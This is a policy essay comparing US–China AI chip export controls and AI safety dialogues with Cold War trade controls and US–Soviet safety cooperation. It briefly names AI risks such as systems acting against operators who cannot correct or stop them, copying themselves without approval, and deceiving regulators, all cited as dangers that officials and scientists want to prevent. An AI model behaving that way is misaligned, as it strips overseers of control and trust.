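# AI Safety Cooperation Between Rival Powers Under Strict Technology Controls

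## Technology denial, safety cooperation and the two rivalries

The United States restricts China's access to the chips needed to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but also talks with China about preventing AI accidents. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls on 16 November 2026, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

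American policy towards the Soviet Union also combined technology denial with safety cooperation. For more than forty years the United States and its allies kept advanced machinery and electronics from communist states, while American and Soviet officials set up emergency communication links and scientists from both countries met to discuss nuclear war. Because that record is long and finished, it can help in judging the US–China record, which is only a few years old.

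### The two policies

Technology denial is a policy of keeping a rival from obtaining certain goods, know-how or services. Its main legal tool is export controls, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Denial is seldom total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Chinese buyers could still get licences for the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, but for nothing more advanced, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

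American officials give two different aims for the controls. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, welcomed the same rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Which aim governs matters greatly for safety cooperation. If the aim is to keep chips out of particular weapons, the United States loses little when AI in a Chinese power grid becomes more dependable. If the aim is to preserve a lead, almost any help that makes Chinese AI work better is a loss, and help with safety becomes hard to separate from other help.

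Safety cooperation covers the steps that rivals take, jointly or in parallel, to make accidents, misuse by outsiders and unintended war less likely. Examples include a phone line between two headquarters and a shared method for testing a dangerous system. Arms control limits what each side may build or deploy. People disagree about where AI talks should sit between the two, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the range of views in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander want only regular meetings at which technical experts compare how they test models and reduce risks. Their proposal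 is the easiest to combine with technology denial because neither government has to give anything up. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that such meetings had changed what either government does.

### Why a state might help a rival avoid accidents

The basic reason is that the damage may not stay in the rival's country. Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of a serious accident in the rival's systems by Δp, and such an accident would do harm H to one's own country. Suppose also that the measure strengthens the rival somewhat, at a cost c to oneself. Sharing the measure then pays when

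Δp × H > c.

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this, but it shows how one government can pursue both policies without contradiction. A government denies its rival advanced chips because they have a large c and do almost nothing for Δp, but it can share an emergency contact number, which has a c near zero. The hard cases lie in between, such as a technique that makes a model obey its operators more reliably and so also makes it a better product. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) points to a Cold War precedent, American and Soviet cooperation on preventing unintended nuclear detonations. H was plainly large in that case, since Soviet commanders might have mistaken an accident on their own soil for an American attack.

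Talks can also provide useful information. Former US officials argue that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese delegates also learn about American weaknesses from these talks, which adds to c.

One objection is that safety help can backfire, because fear of failure is part of what keeps a military from relying on AI. If a measure halves the rate of failure per use, and the rival's commanders then use the system three times as often, the expected number of accidents rises by half. In that case Δp has the wrong sign, and the inequality fails however large H is. How likely this is depends on whether fear of failure or something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits the rival's use.

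Others see denial as the better safety policy. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were using in cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lead may well help against deliberate attack, but it offers much less protection against an accident inside a Chinese system or a criminal group with a downloaded model.

Linkage means making progress in one area of relations conditional on another. A rival can offer safety talks in exchange for looser controls, or break them off when controls tighten. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept off the agenda, and say American negotiators should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese capabilities. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, also wants the talks confined to safety. Bessent likewise said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".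 These are all American views, however. In a statement carried by Global Times, the Chinese commerce ministry called the new controls a departure from the consensus between the two heads of state. That treats the controls as part of the whole relationship, although the ministry's threat of countermeasures did not mention AI talks. Safety talks will stay separate from export controls only as long as both governments keep them separate.

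### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. **Track I** means official talks between governments, such as the US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but Track I is still the only kind of talks that can commit a government.

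The successor to Geneva is the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, which the two governments established in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and China calls the forum the China–US AI Dialogue.

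**Track 1.5** dialogues bring together outside experts and officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state institute in Beijing, began running one on cybersecurity in 2009. Officials could hear the other side's reasoning without their presence counting as a negotiation.

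**Track II** talks are unofficial meetings between experts who may advise their governments but cannot commit them. Since 2023, scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere have met and published joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Siddiqui and colleagues note that a statement from a Beijing meeting proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. The signatories had no power to enforce these limits.

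### What the talks are about

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these through training rather than by hand. A computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. The American company Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos, in April 2026. It found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic decided against a public release. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official US–China talks.

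Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, matters because training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One good AI chip of the early 2020s, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 475 years to perform them. Ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. Customs officers can also stop chips, unlike ideas, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI starts with chips. Denial is better at slowing a rival than at stopping one, because developers can rent chips in another country over a network, a practice that BIS addressed in November 2026, and because better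 algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires.

The dangers under discussion fall roughly into three groups:

- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, whose authors warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) sets that passage beside stronger warnings from the scientists' dialogues.
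- **Misuse by third parties.** Criminals or terrorists use a model to break into computer networks or to help make a biological weapon. Bessent said after the Beijing summit of May 2026 that the two countries would work on keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The US side later wanted to discuss joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, and floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.
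- **Military accidents.** An AI system misreads a radar track or a drone fires without an order, and the other side cannot tell a malfunction from an attack. The two governments have considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether the two countries see the same dangers by comparing 44 government and company documents collected in April 2024. They read each one in its original language, labelled passages by risk, and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy. The result is suggestive, but the documents are old by the standards of AI, and Trump has since rescinded the executive order that supplied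 many of the American passages. The grading also relied on the researchers' judgement, with no formal measure of how well they agreed. The shared concern in these documents mainly means that delegates need not spend their first meetings persuading each other that a problem exists.

### Three tests of coexistence

It is easy to say that denial and cooperation "coexist" and mean very little by it. Two delegations can meet every year, agree on nothing and go home. The word can carry three claims, each more demanding than the last:

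1. **The talks continue.** Meetings go on after controls tighten, or resume after a break.
2. **The talks produce something usable.** Participants come away with something that an officer, an engineer or an official can put to work: a contact list, a reporting procedure, a test method, the design of a safety device.
3. **What they produce changes conduct.** Somebody acts differently because of it. A ministry sends a warning, a laboratory adds a test, a military fits a lock.

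All three assume that the controls stay in force. If talks succeed only after one side lifts its controls, the case is evidence for a trade between the two policies but provides little evidence about whether they can last together.

Continuity is the easiest to check, and unofficial talks can continue even as controls change. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, during which the United States expanded its chip controls several times and later relaxed some of them. Official talks have been less continuous. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last official AI dialogue to May 2024 and finds the gap of more than two years remarkable. We can't conclude from the gap alone that controls caused it, because a new American president also took office in that time.

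A result is usable if someone who was not at the meeting could act on it. A proposal for two governments to notify each other of AI incidents will not be usable until both have named the people who send and receive the messages and agreed on what counts as an incident.

It is hardest to show that cooperation changed conduct, because that requires guessing what would have happened without it. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already favoured this restraint for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it. If so, the statement may have reassured people without changing anyone's conduct. Secrecy also makes changes harder to confirm, and there is usually no record of the accidents that safety measures prevent.

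A small example shows that an announcement may not change behaviour. In September 2026 the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, in the official Chinese account of their Shenzhen meeting (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, edited by Xiong, 2026), Trump used the new term but Xi still spoke of "artificial intelligence".

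### The two rivalries by date

The Soviet case covers more than four decades, long enough for all three tests to produce a result. On the Chinese side, Siddiqui and colleagues date the first semiconductor controls to 2020, and much of the official activity on AI falls in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in May, September and November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The latest chip rule took effect on the day of the third meeting, based on the dates in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The two halves of the table are ordered separately, so events in the same row are not counterparts.

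| Date | United States and Soviet Union | Date | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Western allies found CoCom, their export control committee | 2020 | First semiconductor controls |
| 1957 | First Pugwash conference of scientists | October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips |
| 1963 | Hotline agreement | October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety |
| 1971 | Agreement on nuclear accidents | November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
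| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 2024 | Official AI talks in Geneva |
| 1980 | Tighter US controls after the invasion of Afghanistan | November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions |
| 1988 | Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear tests | May 2026 | Beijing summit; agreement to hold AI talks |
| 1991 | End of the Soviet Union | September 2026 | Washington summit; SI Dialogue established |
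| 1994 | End of CoCom | 16 and 19 November 2026 | New chip rule; Shenzhen meeting |

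## Cold War trade controls and today's AI chip controls

During the Cold War the United States could deny the Soviet Union little on its own, because Soviet buyers turned away by American companies could try West German or Japanese ones. From 1 January 1950 the Western allies therefore coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and published almost nothing. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979), a research arm of the US Congress, pieced together how CoCom worked.

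### How CoCom reached a decision

The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia joined later, bringing the membership to the seventeen countries that the Heritage Foundation lists. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and did not join, but they usually avoided sales that would cause a serious quarrel.

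No treaty bound these governments. They had a gentlemen's agreement to apply, through their own laws, whatever the committee decided unanimously. A sale went through these steps:

1. **The members agreed on what to control.** They kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for dual-use industrial goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most arguments were about the industrial list. Members embargoed some of its goods, allowed others up to a quota, and allowed the rest if the seller's government tracked their use and reported the sale.
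2. **A company asked for an exception.** If it wanted to sell an embargoed item, it applied to its own government, which could take the request to Paris.
3. **Delegates voted.** They met weekly, and a single refusal blocked the sale. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, with an automatic two-week extension, but the American delegation often missed the deadline because several departments in Washington had to review each case.
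4. **The exporter's government enforced the result.** CoCom had no inspectors and no penalties, so only national courts could punish a company that cheated.

A government could override the committee by declaring a national interest. According to a State Department official, members did so only about 12 times in thirty years. This figure makes CoCom look more effective than it was, because governments kept many awkward cases from the committee. Britain did this when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

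The committee approved most requests for exceptions. In 1977 it considered 1,087 and refused 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American companies were also the biggest applicants, because they led the world in computers, which made up 63% of the approved exceptions by value that year. French officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that members vetoed sales of products they could not yet make themselves, then dropped their objections once they could.

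### How strictness rose and fell

The embargo list had 86 items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 170 by August 1954 and to 118 by July 1958, then grew again and settled at around 150. The counts are a crude measure because one entry can cover a single alloy or a whole class of computers.

American aid explains much of Western Europe's early compliance with the embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The US Battle Act allowed Washington to cut off aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never did so, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. European governments then had less to lose by pressing for a shorter list of embargoed goods.

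During détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations that began around 1969, the US government wanted more trade. In 1969 Congress rewrote the export law to encourage sales of dual-use goods, including computers and advanced industrial machinery, as Brendan Thomas-Noone recounts in Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*. The value of approved CoCom exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, not adjusted for inflation. Between 1972 and 1974 the two countries also signed 11 agreements on scientific and technical cooperation, which led to 250 working groups. Because cooperation and trade grew together in these years, détente is poor evidence on whether cooperation can survive strict controls, and the 1950s and 1980s are better tests.

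Trade controls tightened in the 1980s, following the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. After the invasion, Washington stopped approving exceptions for the Soviet Union. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that a decade of loose trade had strengthened the Soviet military. His examples included American machines for making ball bearings, which the Pentagon believed had made Soviet missiles more accurate.

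### The Bucy report

Weinberger's example was a machine for making parts, and the Pentagon had already worried about production for several years. In 1976 a Defense Science Board task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, argued that the United States was controlling the wrong things. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, drew on separate studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four study groups concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products.

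The task force reasoned that teaching a buyer to make jet engines gives away more than selling one, because the buyer can then make many engines and improve them, and the seller cannot take the knowledge back. It wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export: detailed design and manufacturing instructions, "keystone" equipment that completes a production line, and products that come with extensive technical teaching. It would have freed most other products from control. It also advised against relying on buyers' promises about end use, because nobody can check how engineers apply what they have learned.

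The members had a commercial interest in this advice, since many came from companies such as General Electric, Intel and McDonnell Douglas, which stood to gain from freer product sales and had good reason to protect their manufacturing secrets. Still, the technical argument was sound for the industries they studied, and it changed American policy.

It fits AI chips less well. A Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip does not learn how to make one, but it gets the computing power it needs to train a model. The trained model can then be copied at almost no cost. For AI, the product can therefore be worth controlling even if the buyer learns nothing from it.

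The Bucy argument also poses a problem for safety cooperation. According to the task force, the more actively a supplier teaches, the more knowledge passes to the other side, so long joint work between engineers would be both the most useful form of safety cooperation and the most worrying. The task force named the US–Soviet joint commissions, which ran official scientific cooperation, as a concern but did not study them. Scientists can talk more freely under controls on hardware than under controls on know-how, and open research later got its own exemption.

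### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's best-known failure began in 1980, when Soviet buyers wanted machines that could cut very quiet submarine propellers. No member could legally sell them. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, wanted the $17 million contract and colluded with the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg to get round the rules, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Toshiba Machine told Japanese licensing officials it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided the cutting. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*.

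The Soviet Union received eight machines in 1983 and 1984. Norway admitted the violation in early 1987. Japan did so by July, after several months of what an American intelligence officer called "foot-dragging" in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the sale, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

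The US Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment that would have banned Toshiba imports. American companies lobbied against it because they expected to lose millions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987).

It is less certain how much the machines helped Soviet submarines. In a September 1987 statement, the Reagan administration called the sale a serious diversion (Reagan Library, 1987). Toshiba replied that the Soviet Union already had comparable French equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. Both had an obvious interest in their version. The case does establish that the American veto in Paris worked only on sales that somebody declared, since a false statement to a licensing office in Tokyo was enough to avoid it.

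### What the controls cost

In the same year, the US National Academies published the consultant William Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*. Finan estimated the direct, short-run cost of export controls to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Including the knock-on effects of lost exports and research, he estimated a loss of $17.1 billion in national output, or about 0.4%.

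| Part of the estimate | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost export sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost export sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
| Paperwork and administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 |
| Value of denied licences | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on export and foreign sales | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **9.3** |

Nearly two-thirds of the cost came from lost sales to Western customers, who could avoid American licensing by buying elsewhere. The total is rough because it adds lost profits to lost sales, which are different kinds of loss, and leaves out long-term damage to customer relations. Finan thought the total was too low. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the whole study, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

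The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* endorsed controls that allies applied together and accepted that the United States had needed to tighten its own from the late 1970s. Finan's figures suggested cutting controls on goods below the highest level of military importance. These goods made up about 94% of licensed trade and were the easiest to find from foreign suppliers. Strict rules on a small number of critical items would have preserved most of the security benefit at much lower cost.

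The AI chip controls began with that approach, covering only the most powerful chips. But in AI, those are also the chips customers most want to buy, so a narrow control can still be expensive.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. It needed a measure that would separate AI chips from ordinary ones, and the one it now uses is total processing performance (TPP):

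TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length).

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips can process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this advantage. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count these separately in their advertised speeds, so in practice the result is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for data with many zeros.

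Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = 15,824.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on this kind of measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection-speed test, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China.

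BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could replace one large restricted chip with several small unrestricted ones. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if their density reached 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

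The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. It was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and a little less than 0.3 below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia had plainly designed it to stay under them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking tools. The 2026 changes kept the threshold-based chip classification but altered who needs a licence and how officials judge applications.

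### The H20 and H200 reversals

Nvidia's H20 chip had a weak processor but fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security worries, and encouraged them to use domestic chips.

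In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but now judged them case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

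| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 2023 thresholds, but needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Above both limits for case-by-case review |

In nine months the United States went from blocking the H20 to considering licences for a chip with nearly seven times its TPP. Under the rule published in the Federal Register, exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must list remote users from China and several other countries. These checks depend heavily on what buyers declare, a reliance the Bucy task force had warned against. Physical tests can confirm a chip's speed but cannot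 show what someone will train on it a year later.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips that it could not buy by renting them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. This was possible because BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

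The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended much of that freedom on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Officials will review applications case by case.

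"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, as Morrison Foerster explains. That is about 758 H100s or 333 of the newer B200s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 758 H100s would take about 229 days to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. A Chinese developer could do useful work below the threshold, but would have trouble keeping up with the largest laboratories.

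BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing its chips between linked buildings. Separate facilities are harder to police because a customer might rent a modest amount of computing power from each of several operators that don't know about each other. However, training one large model across unconnected sites would be slow and difficult.

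The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

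Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, but it applies in the meantime.

One large exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. These need no licence because, BIS argues, they do not pose the same threat. But the same chips can also train language models, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the data centre knows its customer.

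BIS also formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government had never enforced. This ended a planned export classification for model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, so American export controls now focus more on hardware.

The rule was written in an unusual way. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of blocking action for months, and that McGuire took the announcement as proof that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Bessent has thus pushed for tighter controls while also speaking for the AI understandings with China. That may help the administration keep the two policies consistent, but it also makes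 it easier to trade one for the other.

### Leaks and the size of the gap

Chinese companies gained large-scale access to chips by renting them. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported from a company filing that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Those chips total at least 72 million TPP, six times the new threshold. Spring accounted for 73% of 2025 revenue at Nscale, the British company that provided the chips. An operator that dependent on one Chinese customer has a strong motive to look for an exemption, and ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems.

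Megaspeed, another company that rented out computing power, sold Chinese technology companies the use of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in data centres across South-East Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China itself. Renting out the computing power was largely legal before November 2026, but shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been smuggling.

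Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large training run. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer the size of a hidden trade from court cases, news reports and traders' claims.

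Chinese AI has stayed fairly close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, so this does not show that they failed. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Comparing the best models also leaves out how many users each country's chips can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. Chip shortages may harm these activities more than they harm a single flagship model.

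Chinese laboratories are months behind American ones, so they will face many of the same dangers soon after. American negotiators working on safety cooperation therefore cannot assume that the controls will keep dangerous AI capabilities out of China for long.

### China's own controls

China also practises technology denial. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and industrial machines. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them.

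On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. Foreign manufacturers would need Chinese permission to export many goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and officials would review uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential case by case. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

Ten days earlier BIS had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its new measure for a year. The American suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

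China had used its controls on rare earths to obtain relief from controls imposed on it. This leverage is limited, because high prices and repeated threats encourage other countries to open their own mines and refineries. But a new refinery takes years to build, and a car factory can run out of rare-earth magnets within weeks.

### How the two regimes differ

CoCom let the allies vote on export controls. They used their votes to shorten the list of controlled goods and to approve each other's sales, but the controls they accepted applied in every major industrial country in the Western alliance. Today's chip controls rest much more on American law alone. The United States can act this way because American companies design the leading AI chips and factories abroad make them with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted some exports of chipmaking machines, but no allied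 committee votes on which chips countries such as Malaysia may import.

The November rule relies on threats instead of a vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export rules, among other consequences. The Battle Act contained a similar threat in the 1950s, but Washington avoided carrying it out against its allies, and it may find punishing Singapore or Brazil just as hard now. Washington can tighten unilateral controls faster than it could tighten CoCom's, but it can also loosen them faster, because one president could approve the H200 without persuading any ally.

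Trade with the Soviet Union was small enough for most American companies to ignore. Finan estimates that in 1985 the United States licensed only $2 billion to $3 billion of exports to the Soviet bloc and China combined, compared with about $78 billion to Western destinations. US goods trade with China was worth about $580 billion in 2024. American businesses therefore have a much stronger reason to lobby against controls on China, and Chinese buyers have more ways to obtain chips through ordinary trade.

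The Soviet Union also had little that American factories needed. It could complain about CoCom or evade it through spying and smuggling, but unlike China, it could not close an American car plant by withholding a metal. China also has a far stronger scientific base than the Soviet Union had, and Brookings points out that Washington cannot count on negotiating from the technological lead it held for most of the Cold War.

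Moscow lacked the leverage Beijing has to make Washington loosen export controls, so American officials could discuss nuclear accidents without much fear that the Soviets would demand a looser CoCom embargo in return. Beijing has already got Washington to suspend one control by threatening to restrict supplies, and chip access has come up on and off in trade negotiations since 2025. American negotiators who want to keep AI safety talks separate from export controls have to do so while their own government treats some of those controls as negotiable.

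## The rules that kept open research outside the controls

American export controls cover know-how as well as goods, so a scientist may need a government licence to explain a manufacturing process to a Soviet or Chinese visitor. Scientists from rival countries still routinely talk without one because the fundamental research exclusion, a US rule, leaves research meant for open publication outside the controls. American and Chinese scientists rely on this rule when they discuss AI safety. It grew out of a series of disputes over who could attend conferences.

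### The conference disputes of 1980–82

In February 1980, two months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries to a conference. The conference was on bubble memory, which stores computer data in tiny magnetised regions. Physics Today reported that the society had to "disinvite" several Soviet-bloc scientists. That same month, the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who wanted to attend a meeting on nuclear fusion, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*.

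Officials mainly wanted to know whether a meeting was open, which meant that anyone could attend and that the material had appeared in print or soon would. In autumn 1980 FBI agents questioned the organisers of another Vacuum Society meeting about this. The meeting went ahead because the society happened to publish the proceedings. Around the same time the Commerce Department told Cornell University to guarantee that an Eastern European visitor would learn only what was already public. Cornell thought this would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation.

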